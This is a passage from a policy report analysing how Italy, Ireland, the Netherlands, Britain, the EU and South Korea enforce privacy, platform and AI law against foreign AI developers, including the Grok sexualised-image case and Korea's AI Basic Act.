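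After the court's reasoning became public on 28 May 2026, the legal scholar Theodore Christakis and the lawyer Giulio Monga argued in *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026) that the court had taken the case from Italy without showing that Ireland could decide it. A lead authority has its powers because the company is established in its country, and OpenAI had no establishment in Ireland when it launched ChatGPT. There may therefore be no authority that can punish what OpenAI did across Europe before it was established in Ireland.

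They also fear that other companies will copy the sequence. DeepSeek has no EU establishment, and about a dozen European authorities are investigating it separately. If DeepSeek had a subsidiary recognised a month before one of these authorities issued a fine, then under the Rome court's reasoning that fine would be invalid and all the other pending cases would end.

The law firm ADVANT Nctm defends the annulment in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026). It expects Ireland to take up the alleged breaches, so that the file "merely changes hands", and considers the judgment consistent with earlier Italian case law. That case law is weak support. The judgment cites two rulings from Italy's highest court, the Court of Cassation, that make the Garante's power over a company depend on the company having a presence in Italy. Taken literally, these rulings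 would also prevent Italy from fining Clearview, even though the GDPR can apply to companies abroad.

Colla's reading of the EDPB opinion is reasonable, since under the opinion "any" pending proceeding moves to the new lead authority. A date is also easier to apply than a distinction between finished and continuing breaches. But the critics are right that she left a serious question open. Ireland could presumably act for its own ChatGPT users from 2023, but its power to punish what happened to Italians before February 2024 is much less certain. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) found in March that no other European authority had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch.

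A company that copied OpenAI by setting up a real subsidiary in Dublin would also become easier to fine than one like Clearview. The EU as a whole may gain from this, but Italy loses because it has to rely on Ireland's regulator to punish breaches against Italian residents, and Ireland has collected very little of the fines it has imposed.

The ruling came from a single judge at first instance. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, noted in June that the Garante could still appeal to the Court of Cassation. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026) ends with the annulment and lists no appeal.

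### The order against DeepSeek

DeepSeek's chatbot became popular around the world in January 2025. On 28 January the Garante asked the two Chinese companies behind it what personal data they collected, on what legal basis, and whether they stored it in China. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante called the answer completely insufficient, and on 30 January it ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data.

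DeepSeek's legal position was weak because the GDPR covers a foreign company that offers a service to people in the EU, even if the service is free. OpenAI had made a milder argument, that the law applied to ChatGPT only once Europeans had discovered it. The Garante considered that putting a free, easy-to-use service online for the whole world was enough to show an intention to offer it in Europe.

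But DeepSeek had less reason than OpenAI to negotiate. It had no establishment in the EU, and its chatbot was free, so it had few Italian subscriptions to lose. The order mainly affected the app's distribution, though the app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the day before the Garante issued the order. People who had already installed the app or who used the website could apparently keep using DeepSeek, at least at first.

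The order could not remove the model itself from Italy, because R1, DeepSeek's main model at the time, was open-weight and other companies hosted copies of it. Most of the Garante's concerns would not apply to a copy running on an Italian company's own computers, because it sends no data to China. Such copies would be a much bigger problem for a regulator worried about what a model can do rather than where its users' data goes.

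In March 2026, the Cross-Border Data Forum described the ban as continuing and DeepSeek as "effectively excluded" from the Italian market. This description is more accurate for the app than for the open-weight model. DeepSeek has been more cooperative with Italy's competition authority. In January 2026, the authority announced that it had closed a separate case after the company promised clearer warnings about false answers. That promise is hard to reconcile with the company's claim that it does not operate in Italy.

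The Garante has continued to use provisional orders against companies over which it has little practical power. Garante Privacy (2026) describes one against a company in the British Virgin Islands that runs Clothoff, an app that generates fake nude images of people.

### What Ireland obtained from Meta and X

Meta and X have their European headquarters in Dublin, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the lead data protection regulator for both. In 2024 it obtained concessions from both companies on training data without fining either. These concessions concerned model development more directly than most of Italy's conditions did.

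Meta planned to train its models on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram in Europe. In June 2024, it agreed to pause the plan after talks with the Commission. The Commission then asked the EDPB for an opinion on AI training, which the board adopted in December. Meta resumed in May 2025 with clearer notices, an easier way to object, and measures to remove identifying details from the data and filter the models' answers. The Cross-Border Data Forum considers these conditions very different from Meta's original proposal. That seems overstated, because Meta kept the plan's central feature of using people's posts unless they objected.

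The pause also meant Europeans waited longer for Meta's AI assistant. Meta said in June 2024 that it could not launch the assistant in Europe without local data, because the product would be second-rate. But it launched a limited version in March 2025, before it resumed training on Europeans' posts, so the data turned out not to be essential.

The Commission was more forceful with X, which was using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In August 2024 it made an urgent application to the Irish High Court, the first time a lead authority had used such powers over AI. X agreed within days to suspend the processing, and in September it made that undertaking permanent. The undertaking covered posts that X had processed between 7 May and 1 August 2024. It did not settle whether X could train on later ones, and in April 2025 the Commission opened an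 inquiry into Grok's training data. (European regulators later took up Grok's sexualised images as well.)

### Quick orders and slow penalties

These cases give some support to the view that quick interventions change products while penalties fail. OpenAI changed ChatGPT within a month, Meta paused for almost a year and X gave up a set of training data, but the only fine had no effect.

The order probably sped up some of OpenAI's changes more than it caused them. The Cross-Border Data Forum argues that OpenAI would not have made its changes, or set up in Europe, voluntarily. But OpenAI told the Garante that its lawyers had begun work on the legal basis for training in January 2023, and that in February it had added a form for users to keep their conversations out of training. It had also incorporated its Irish subsidiary before the order. The order's effect is clearer for the age check and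 for people who had never used ChatGPT. OpenAI had no age check before the order, and it admitted that non-users had no way to object until the Garante intervened.

Italy's speed worked less well against DeepSeek, which received the same kind of order as OpenAI but disputed that the law applied to it at all. In terms of the bargaining model, OpenAI could keep a valuable market by making fairly cheap changes, while DeepSeek had little revenue at risk in Italy.

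Orders also depend partly on penalties. A company that disobeys an order under the GDPR can be fined up to 20 million euros or 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and that threat backed the Garante's nine conditions. OpenAI met the media campaign condition least well, and once the court annulled the fine, that failure cost the company only its legal expenses. A developer that expects courts to annul every fine has less reason to obey the next order in full.

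The Italian fine failed partly because the Garante was slow. It took ten months to move from the emergency order to formal proceedings, and nine more to reach a decision. If it had decided before 15 February 2024, it would still have been competent to decide under the court's reasoning, although OpenAI could still have won on another ground.

Italy is less able to act alone against OpenAI now that the Irish data protection authority is the company's lead authority under the GDPR. The regulation still lets any national authority take provisional measures in urgent cases, so the Garante could probably issue another order like the one from March 2023. But such measures can last no more than three months, and the Irish authority would normally have to impose any fine for the same conduct.

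## Grok's sexualised images and the regulators that acted against them

In the last days of 2025, people began using xAI's chatbot Grok to undress strangers in photographs and post the results on X. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* lists the European Commission and seven governments that opened inquiries, demanded takedowns or blocked Grok. They used different methods against the same companies within a few weeks, so the case is better than Italy's orders for comparing quick and slow enforcement. X had a large European audience and a subsidiary in Dublin, so it could not ignore regulators as easily as Clearview has.

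### What Grok produced

Musk announced on or around 29 December that X users could use Grok to edit pictures on the platform, according to the Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026). A user could tag the @grok account under a woman's photo and ask it to put her in a bikini. Grok would then post the edited picture publicly in reply. xAI also offered image tools in a separate Grok app and on its website.

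The most widely cited estimate of how many sexualised images Grok posted on X comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. It counted the sexualised images in a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images Grok posted there over 11 days. Scaling up, it estimated a total of about 3 million, including 23,338 that appeared to show children. The New York Times used a narrower category, sexualised images of women, and estimated about 1.8 million over nine days.

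The Center counted pictures of people in underwear or swimwear, many of which break no law. It did not examine the original photos or the users' requests, so it could not tell how many images showed real people who had not consented. The estimate for children is based on only about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could shift it by a fifth in either direction. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, refers to at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, a stronger description than the Center used. But even a tenth of the Center's total would be about 27,000 sexualised images a day.

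### The official responses

| Authority and date in 2026 | Legal power | Demand | Response by X or xAI | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, 10 January | Ministry rules for online services | Prevent sexual deepfakes | Promised safeguards in writing | Unblocked Grok on conditions, 1 February |
| Malaysia, 11 January | Communications and Multimedia Act | Prevent sexual deepfakes | Added safeguards | Unblocked Grok, 23 January |
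| Philippines, mid-January | Blocking order to internet providers | Prevent sexual deepfakes | Promised to change its image tools | Decided to unblock Grok, 21 January |
| Britain (Ofcom), 12 January | Online Safety Act | Supply information; protect users from illegal content | Answered Ofcom; fixed a flaw in its age checks | Open; narrowed on 14 October |
| European Commission, 26 January | Digital Services Act | Assess and reduce the risks of Grok on X | Had tightened Grok before the case opened | Undecided on 3 December |
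| France (Paris prosecutors), January | Criminal law | Give evidence | Denied wrongdoing | Under way in March |
| Britain (ICO), 3 February; Ireland, 17 February | Data protection law | Show that Grok's use of personal data was lawful | Said its safeguards were adequate | Under way in May |
| Netherlands (Amsterdam court), 26 March | GDPR and tort law | Stop undressing Dutch residents and making child abuse images | Argued that its safeguards already prevented this | Order with daily penalties |

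The Southeast Asian blocks applied to Grok but not to X. People in Malaysia could still use the chatbot through X or a VPN, so the block there served mainly as a public rebuke.

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain itself, according to RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom Launches Probe Into X Over Online Safety Concerns*. It opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026). In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to order payment companies and advertisers to withdraw from the platform, or internet providers to block it.

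In February Ofcom announced that its researchers would test X and Grok with their own accounts and devices (Digital Policy Alert). On 14 October it narrowed its investigation to illegal content, including the intimate images that prompted the case. It set aside X's duties to protect children from harmful content such as pornography, without making a finding on them. X had just fixed a flaw that let some unverified accounts see age-restricted pornography, but Ofcom said this was not directly related to the reports about Grok. In December Ofcom was still gathering evidence and had not issued a provisional finding. The commitments X made in May on hate and terrorist content belong to a separate matter (Figueiredo, 2026, *X commitments on illegal content separate from Grok probe, UK regulator says*).

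In January, French prosecutors added Grok's sexual deepfakes to their existing investigation of X's algorithms. They searched the company's Paris office on 3 February and summoned Musk to an interview in April. In March, Le Monde reported that the prosecutors suspected him of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value. A criminal inquiry, like noyb's complaint against Clearview's managers, can threaten individuals as well as a company.

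### The Dutch order

The Amsterdam case produced the most demanding order. Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that fights online sexual abuse, wrote to the companies on 4 February, asked the court for a hearing on 19 February and won on 26 March. The GDPR lets people sue in the country where they live, so Offlimits did not have to wait for X's lead regulator in Ireland. The judge also accepted jurisdiction over the two American companies, xAI and X Corp, which had sent lawyers to defend the case.

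The order forbids xAI to generate or distribute images that undress Dutch residents without their explicit consent, or to produce child sexual abuse material in the Netherlands. X may not offer Grok on its platform while Grok breaks those rules, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non-consensual nude images* (2026) reports a penalty of 100,000 euros a day for each of the three companies, up to 10 million euros each. The Irish company is probably the easiest to collect from, because other EU countries enforce Dutch judgments.

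The ruling protects people who live in the Netherlands, but Offlimits (2026) argues that it has a worldwide effect. Grok does not check where the person in a photo lives, so xAI can obey only by removing the undressing function for everyone. Clearview similarly said it could not delete French residents' data because it did not know where the people in its photos lived. Offlimits is right about the practical effect, since a user in Texas can upload a photo of someone from Utrecht. A woman in Belgium would benefit too, but she could not enforce the order if xAI found a way to protect only Dutch residents.

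### Changes everywhere and changes in some countries

| Date in 2026 | Change | Where it applied | Pressure beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 January | Stronger filters against sexualised images of children | Apparently everywhere | Public outcry; a 72-hour demand from India on 2 January |
| 9 January | Image generation on X for paying users only | Everywhere | Ofcom's deadline on the same day |
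| 14 January | @grok stops editing real people into revealing clothes | Everywhere | Indonesian and Malaysian blocks; Ofcom's investigation; a Californian inquiry |
| 14 January | Grok on X stops generating images of real people in such clothes | Only countries where the images are illegal | The same |
| 20 January | Tighter limits on images of real people in revealing clothes | Everywhere, according to the companies | Blocks in force in three countries |
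| By October | Age-restricted pornography hidden consistently from unverified accounts | Users subject to X's age checks | Ofcom's evidence |

The order of events suggests that the blocks and Ofcom's early demands had some effect, but we can't separate their effects from each other or from that of the bad publicity. Foreign governments also can't be given all the credit, because xAI is based in Palo Alto and California's attorney general announced an inquiry on the day of the 14 January changes. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes* notes that Ofcom called those changes a "welcome development" but kept its investigation open. The European Commission had told X to keep its documents about Grok, but it opened its formal case only after all the January changes.

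All these measures limited what Grok would produce or who could use it. None is known to have required xAI to retrain a model, which helps explain why the company could introduce them within days and, in one case, only for certain countries.

### Tests of the safeguards

The Guardian reported on 16 January that it had used Grok to turn photos of real, fully clothed women into videos of them stripping to bikinis, and had posted the videos on X. Reuters reporters then gave Grok pictures of themselves and colleagues and asked for sexualised versions, often saying that the person had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests (82 per cent) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67 per cent) in late January, after the last of the month's changes. With so few requests, the fall could be due to chance.

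On 6 March the companies' lawyers wrote that they "categorically" rejected any suggestion that Grok still allowed sexualised images of real people. Three days later Offlimits used Grok to make a video of a real man undressing. The Amsterdam District Court also noted that the companies claimed to have made it impossible to generate child abuse images while arguing that nobody could guarantee complete compliance. The companies' measures of 4 and 20 January apparently did not cover the standalone app.

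In June, a WIRED investigation found explicit fakes of famous women still hosted on Grok's platform. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reports that xAI removed the fakes that WIRED had found. These tests show that the filters let some sexualised images through, but not how many people still made. The number on X probably fell a good deal after January, because @grok no longer undressed people in images for anyone who asked.

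### Quick blocks and slow investigations

A company loses users as soon as a government blocks its service, and a block requires little proof. But a government that lifts the block in return for a promise still has to find out whether the company kept it. Reuters obtained its second set of images in the week after Malaysia restored access. A block also can't stop people abroad from making sexual images of a country's residents. While Grok was offline in Jakarta, a user in Texas could still upload an Indonesian woman's photo to it.

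A regulator can use an investigation to make a company hand over internal documents and to support a fine that survives an appeal. Ofcom (2026) defended its slower procedure by saying that decisions have to "stick". It also warned that the law sets a high bar for blocking a site and that a block affects freedom of expression. The concern about expression is fair for X, where most users had nothing to do with the images, though blocking only Grok would have affected far less speech.

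The Commission's Grok case would end in August 2028 if it took as long as the Commission's earlier case against X, measured from opening to an approved plan. The Commission opened the earlier case in December 2023 and fined X 120 million euros two years later for misleading users with its blue verification ticks, keeping an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstructing researchers. On 15 July 2026 it approved X's plan to correct breaches, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). The Commission is also under American pressure to relax its platform rules.

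The Dutch proceedings combined some advantages of both approaches. They took seven weeks, the judge heard both sides and examined a test of the product, and the order restricted the harmful function without closing X. Other countries could copy this method if their law lets a charity sue on behalf of potential victims.

### Rules for platforms and rules for models

Britain's Online Safety Act mainly regulates search engines, pornography sites and services on which users share content. The Act covers Grok on X because users share its images there. In the standalone app, users talk only to the chatbot, so Ofcom generally has no power over the images they make unless these are pornographic, and then the Act requires only an age check. Ofcom therefore concluded that it could not investigate standalone Grok for creating illegal images. Since 6 February it has been a crime in Britain to create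 such images of adults without their consent, or to ask for them. This offence can be used against British users but gives Ofcom no extra power over xAI.

The EU's Digital Services Act has a similar limit. It requires very large platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including the spread of illegal content, and to send the Commission a special report before launching a feature that critically changes those risks. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced an inquiry into whether X had met these duties.

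Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. This seems right for the @grok account, which published its images on X. xAI and X are formally separate companies, but xAI had owned X since March 2025. The argument is weaker for the standalone app, at least when its images never reach X. If the Commission lets platforms decide which built-in services to report on, the duty to assess risks will do little to prevent similar cases.

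Data protection law applies more directly to the model itself. The British privacy regulator's inquiry covers Grok's development as well as its use. Ireland's inquiry concerns whether X built data protection into the design. It adds to the earlier inquiry that followed X's undertaking on training data.

A private lawsuit may go further. Jess Asato, a British MP whom Grok users depicted in sexualised scenes, has asked the High Court to order "effective and permanent technical measures" against such images of her. Her lawyers blame the way xAI built and trained Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). If she wins, a British court would require an American developer to change how its product behaves, though perhaps only for images of her.

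### The EU ban on nudification tools

The EU responded to the same gap by amending its AI Act. Fifty-seven members of the European Parliament asked for a ban on AI tools that undress people in images, according to CADE's *EU lawmakers urge ban on AI nudification apps after Grok controversy*. EU negotiators agreed on a ban in May 2026, and it took effect on 2 December. It prohibits selling AI systems designed to make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, and using AI systems to make such content.

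The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026) lists a further prohibition, on selling systems that lack reasonable measures to prevent such images. This prohibition is the most relevant to Grok, a general chatbot that xAI did not design for undressing people. It also applies to the standalone app, whether or not anyone shares the images on a platform. Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of suitable safeguards. The main dispute is likely to be how many failures a "reasonable" filter may have, as it was in Amsterdam. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

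Vergnolle doubts that adding rules is better than enforcing the ones Europe already has. Her case is strong for X, because the Digital Services Act already required the company to assess the risks of Grok's image tools before launching them in Europe. A second law would not have sped up the Commission's investigation.

The case for the ban rests more on other services. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, argue that the existing rules apply only after the harm is done, rely on victims to report it and place their strongest duties on the largest platforms, while most of the harm occurs on small, often offshore sites. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 of them, 46 of whom were women, to deepfake pornography. Of the 50, eight women appeared in manipulated images that were still online, while 22 members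 were featured on pages that put a link to an undressing tool beside their biography or portrait. Many of the other results were traces left in search engines.

In January, Andrews reported in *MEPs press European Commission for clarity on legality of deepfake apps* that some members of the Parliament wanted both a ban and full use of the existing law. This is the most sensible position, because the existing law covered Grok on X well enough but placed no comparable duty on the makers of standalone tools.

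Enforcing the ban will be harder than passing it. National authorities and the EU's AI Office can fine companies up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, but a small company with no European assets has as little reason to pay as Clearview does. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December, a day after the ban took effect, that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, though that is too soon to judge the law.

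The Commission therefore began with companies it can reach. On the day the ban took effect, it asked Google, Apple and Meta how they keep nudification apps off their services, according to the Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. It asked under the Digital Services Act, so enforcement of the new ban already depends partly on the older law. Shultz and colleagues want similar duties for payment providers, web hosts and domain name registrars, because an offshore site would struggle to make money or stay online without their services.

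## South Korea's AI Basic Act and the laws of other states without frontier developers

South Korea has a law specifically about AI, and some of its duties apply to companies that train very large models abroad. The regulators that acted against Grok relied mostly on laws about platforms, personal data and crime. The National Assembly combined 19 bills into the AI Basic Act and passed it on 26 December 2024, during the crisis that followed President Yoon Suk Yeol's declaration of martial law. The Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Only the EU had passed a comprehensive AI law earlier, according to Choi in *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*. ("Basic Act" and "Framework Act" translate the same Korean title.)

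Most of the Act is industrial policy. It has 17 articles on developing AI and the AI industry, including start-ups and data centres, and six on the responsibilities of companies (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2026).

### How the Act reaches foreign companies

Article 4 applies the Act to conduct abroad that affects Korea's market or users, according to Chambers' *A New Era for AI*. As with competition law, Korea's right to regulate OpenAI or DeepSeek is in little doubt. The Act exempts AI that serves only defence or national security.

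Many of the Act's duties depend on what a system is used for. CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), lists "high-impact" uses such as medical devices, nuclear plants, hiring, loans and the assessment of school pupils. According to the law firm Shin & Kim, a company in one of these areas has to manage the risks, explain how the system works, protect users, put a person in charge and keep records for five years. These duties probably fall mostly on companies in Korea, such as a bank that uses AI to assess loans.

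Article 32 matters more to a foreign developer. Its safety duties apply only to systems trained with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations, or individual calculations. According to the International Trade Administration, a US government agency that advises exporters, the system must also use state-of-the-art technology and have a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights. The operator of such a system must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, prepare for safety incidents and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

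A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data. By that formula, a model that uses all of its trillion parameters at every step would cross the Korean threshold at about 17 trillion tokens. The ministry's guidelines describe this sort of theoretical estimate as well as statistical methods and hardware logs, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*. All of these require information that developers often keep secret, so the ministry will depend heavily on what companies tell it.

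The EU presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Korean threshold. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would normally face extra duties in Europe but none under Article 32 of the Korean act. California's 2025 law on frontier models, SB 53, uses the same 10²⁶ threshold as Korea. An American developer whose model exceeds it will therefore often already have to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents at home, which makes Korea's requirements easier to meet and less likely to change what the developer does.

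### The domestic representative

Under Article 36, a foreign AI company with no address or office in Korea has to appoint a representative there if it meets any of four conditions. Shin & Kim cite Article 29 of the Act's enforcement decree for these conditions.

| Condition | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Total revenue in the previous year | At least 1 trillion won (roughly 700 million dollars) |
| Revenue from AI services in the previous year | At least 10 billion won (roughly 7 million dollars) |
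| Users in Korea | At least 1 million a day on average over the last three months of the previous year |
| Past conduct | A fine for defying a corrective order |

The second threshold is low enough to cover every well-known developer that lacks a Korean office. When the ministry presented its plans in September 2025, Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* reported that the rule would apply to both companies.

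The representative files the safety results for very large systems, applies for rulings on whether a system is high-impact, and helps with safety measures for high-impact systems. Lawyers at Lee & Ko, writing for Chambers, say the law treats the representative's violations as the foreign company's own. Having a representative gives the ministry someone to serve with papers, which Greece lacked in the Clearview case, but it does not give the ministry assets to seize.

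Korea's privacy law already had a similar rule on representatives, with mixed results. Lawmakers tightened it in 2025 because of concerns that many representatives were a formality, according to Asia Business Daily's *Stricter Personal Information Responsibility for Overseas Operators*. Foreign companies now have to supervise the representatives they appoint. Digital Today reported that OpenAI had appointed one under the privacy law and updated its Korean privacy policy a day before the deadline. OpenAI also said it would follow the AI Basic Act's rule on representatives, an early sign that the Act can at least get foreign companies to appoint them.

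### A maximum fine of 30 million won

The ministry can investigate a suspected breach and order the company to stop or correct it. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly 20,000 dollars. For breaches of the high-impact rules, the ministry can fine a company only if it has defied a corrective order (Chambers, *Doing Business In*, 2026). A company that fails to appoint a representative can be fined without a prior order.

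The Ministry of Science and ICT also promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines. If it keeps that promise, it will not fine any company before 22 January 2027.

For a company that just meets the revenue threshold of 1 trillion won, the maximum fine is 0.003 per cent of a year's revenue. The EU's maximum fine for breaking its ban on nudification tools, 7 per cent of turnover, would cost the same company 70 billion won, more than 2,000 times as much. For a large developer, the Korean fine is an even smaller share of revenue. The size of Italy's fine, as a share of turnover, implies that OpenAI took in about 950 million euros in 2023. At that rate, OpenAI took in the equivalent of the Korean maximum in about ten minutes, and its revenue has since grown many times.

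In the bargaining model, a fine this small adds almost nothing to the cost of defiance, even if the state is certain to collect it. The developer's decision depends mainly on the cost of compliance and the chance of losing the market. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the Korean market is worth 200 million dollars to a developer, and that a representative and the safety reports cost it 1 million. The developer complies if it thinks the chance that Korea will block it is above about 0.5 per cent. If a duty cost 30 million, the chance would have to exceed 15 per cent. A token fine may be enough to get a developer to file paperwork, but it could not make one retrain a model.

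Foreign AI companies do face some risk of losing access to the South Korean market, though under privacy law rather than the AI Basic Act. In early 2025, DeepSeek suspended downloads of its app there for about two months while it dealt with the privacy regulator's objections.

Preference in public procurement is another incentive. Shin & Kim note that government bodies should favor products whose makers have assessed the products' impact on people's rights. Shin & Kim (2026) reported that in May 2026 the ministry proposed an official check on which AI products qualify for priority in public procurement. The government amended the decree in July. A public contract could easily be worth more than the maximum fine, but developers that sell mainly to consumers have less reason to care.

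Companies seem to mind the filing duty more than the penalty. In October 2025 BSA, a software industry lobby, asked the ministry not to rely on a simple computing threshold and to let companies withhold their safety documents unless officials were investigating actual harm. Regular filing would let the ministry see how a developer assesses its own risks before anything goes wrong, which may be the most useful thing Korea gets from the Act.

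### The law in twenty jurisdictions

Few other states without a frontier developer have gone as far as Korea. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) looks for rules on general-purpose AI in 19 countries and the EU. The countries range from France, Britain and Japan to Peru, Nigeria and Kenya. The researchers chose the sample for regional spread and for the languages they could read, then scored each jurisdiction's economic, technical and diplomatic weight to check that the sample covered a wide range.

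Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, researchers searched statutes, decrees, official guidance, strategies and bills for provisions on assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. A document counted if it defined general-purpose AI or a type of it, such as generative AI, or if it dealt with a risk specific to such models. The researchers recorded each document's legal form separately from its wording, because nonbinding guidance often contains the word "must". They recorded an absence when a completed search found nothing. An AI model proposed most of the entries, researchers checked each one against the original text, and outside experts reviewed the results for each jurisdiction.

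The 101 documents contained 382 provisions, of which 85, or 22 per cent, were in binding law. The EU had 26 of these and Brazil had 18, mostly about courts, elections and crime. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions had no binding provisions of their own. Six of the jurisdictions show that the number of provisions is a poor guide to their force.

| Jurisdiction | Provisions | Binding | Whom the binding provisions mainly reach |
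|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 44 | 12 | Online platforms and people who commit crimes with AI |
| United Arab Emirates | 32 | 2 | Businesses in a Dubai financial zone |
| Japan | 25 | 0 | Nobody |
| India | 20 | 1 | Online intermediaries |
| South Korea | 16 | 8 | AI developers and companies that build on their models |
| Israel | 8 | 0 | Nobody |

The gap is clearest in evaluation. Of 136 provisions about testing AI or checking claims about it, six were binding and 90 allowed or required self-assessment. Most named a kind of test without specifying what result would count as failure. Eleven jurisdictions had set up a body to evaluate AI, but only the EU's AI Office could act on what it found. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, tests models that companies choose to submit and cannot order changes to them.

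The prohibitions are also hard to use against a developer. Of the 127 prohibitions, 90 banned a use of AI and 24 banned a capability. A regulator can test for a dangerous capability before release, but it can enforce a ban on a use only after someone has broken it. More than half of the prohibitions did not specify how to detect a breach. Schwab and colleagues found only 27 rules on reporting serious incidents, and three of these set both a deadline and a penalty for missing it. Two of the three were European, and the third covered AI in Brazil's courts.

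Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile have drafted much stronger laws, with binding duties on developers, but had passed none of them by the end of July. Two Chilean experts told the researchers they did not expect their country's bill to advance in its present form. The Kenyan and Nigerian drafts are among the most demanding in the sample, although both countries have less market power than Korea or Japan. If they enforced such duties alone, a company might well leave, as in the last row of the bargaining table.

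### Where Korea fits

Schwab and colleagues state in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer. Their chapter on evaluation contradicts this by counting Article 30 of the Korean Act as a binding provision that applies to the company that built the model. The abstract is probably right, because the Korea Legislation Research Institute translates the title of Article 30 as "Support for verification and certification of AI safety and trustworthiness", which suggests that the article offers help to companies that want certification.

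Korea's binding duties on developers come mainly from Article 32, and the researchers class them as risk assessment. They describe the EU and Korea as the only places where such duties are in force across the whole economy. In a risk assessment, a developer works out what could go wrong with a model and what to do about it. An evaluation measures what the model does, for example by attacking its safeguards, as the EU requires for models with systemic risk. Korea's guidelines treat such attacks, known as red-teaming, as good practice. A developer could hardly assess a large model properly without some testing, but the Act seems to let the developer choose the tests.

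Korea's rules also give its regulator less information after something goes wrong. Neither the Act nor the original decree created a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. The only Korean reporting rule the researchers found is in voluntary guidelines for financial companies. The ministry was consulting on a further notice for operators above the computing threshold, which might fill part of the gap.

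### What the mapping leaves out

The 22 per cent is a share of provisions in a chosen sample, and Schwab and colleagues warn against generalising from it. They normally made one entry for each section of a document, so a long guideline can outweigh a short statute. They also based their categories partly on the EU's AI Act, which helps the EU score well. Nobody on the team read Korean well enough, so they relied on machine translation with further checks for South Korea, the country that matters most to their finding about developers.

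The mapping mostly excludes laws that do not mention AI, which is a bigger problem for judging autonomy. It appears to omit the GDPR for that reason, yet Italy used the GDPR to make OpenAI change ChatGPT within a month. States have more power over foreign AI companies than a count of AI provisions suggests, at least over how those companies treat users and their data.

Written law can also be a poor guide to what companies do. An expert on Japan told the researchers that companies there understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", although the sample included no binding Japanese provision. In the United Arab Emirates, a bank that ignores the central bank's guidance on AI risks losing its licence. Chatbots on Chilean shopping sites began to identify themselves as AI after the consumer agency only recommended it. But these pressures work on companies that already depend on the authority concerned,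 and OpenAI has no Emirati banking licence that the central bank could revoke.

### Leicht's case against regulating development from abroad

Anton Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that middle powers should stop trying to constrain frontier development through their own laws. He says such laws were always of doubtful use and now do harm. He addresses people who work on AI safety, many of whom have campaigned for these laws.

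Leicht accepts the legal principle that regulators govern only access to their own market, but thinks it makes little practical difference. If a company needs a market and cannot build a separate model for it, a condition on entry changes how it develops AI. U.S. governments will see that as foreign control of an American industry, and he expects resistance from Democrats as well as Republicans.

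His main example is the EU's AI Act, with its repeated delays. He concedes that the safety chapter of its code of practice is effective, but predicts that developers will ask the US administration for help as soon as a requirement becomes a real burden. He is also unsure whether the European rules, despite the effort they took, reveal much more about developers than California's law does.

Leicht thinks the conditions that once favoured this kind of law are gone. He argues that the GDPR succeeded because mid-level officials could build a compliance system before senior politicians paid much attention. AI is already a prominent issue, and the US government now watches for foreign rules on US technology companies, so each new attempt meets opposition earlier.

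He thinks the harm occurs in both the United States and middle powers. In the United States, opponents can dismiss safety proposals as "European-style", and open talk of constraining America through foreign law makes its government more hostile to treaties. In middle powers, safety advocates ask governments to use their limited influence with Washington for a benefit that goes mostly to the rest of the world. The advocates thereby lose credibility that they could use to prepare their own countries for AI misuse and job losses. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers should instead compete at adopting frontier AI.

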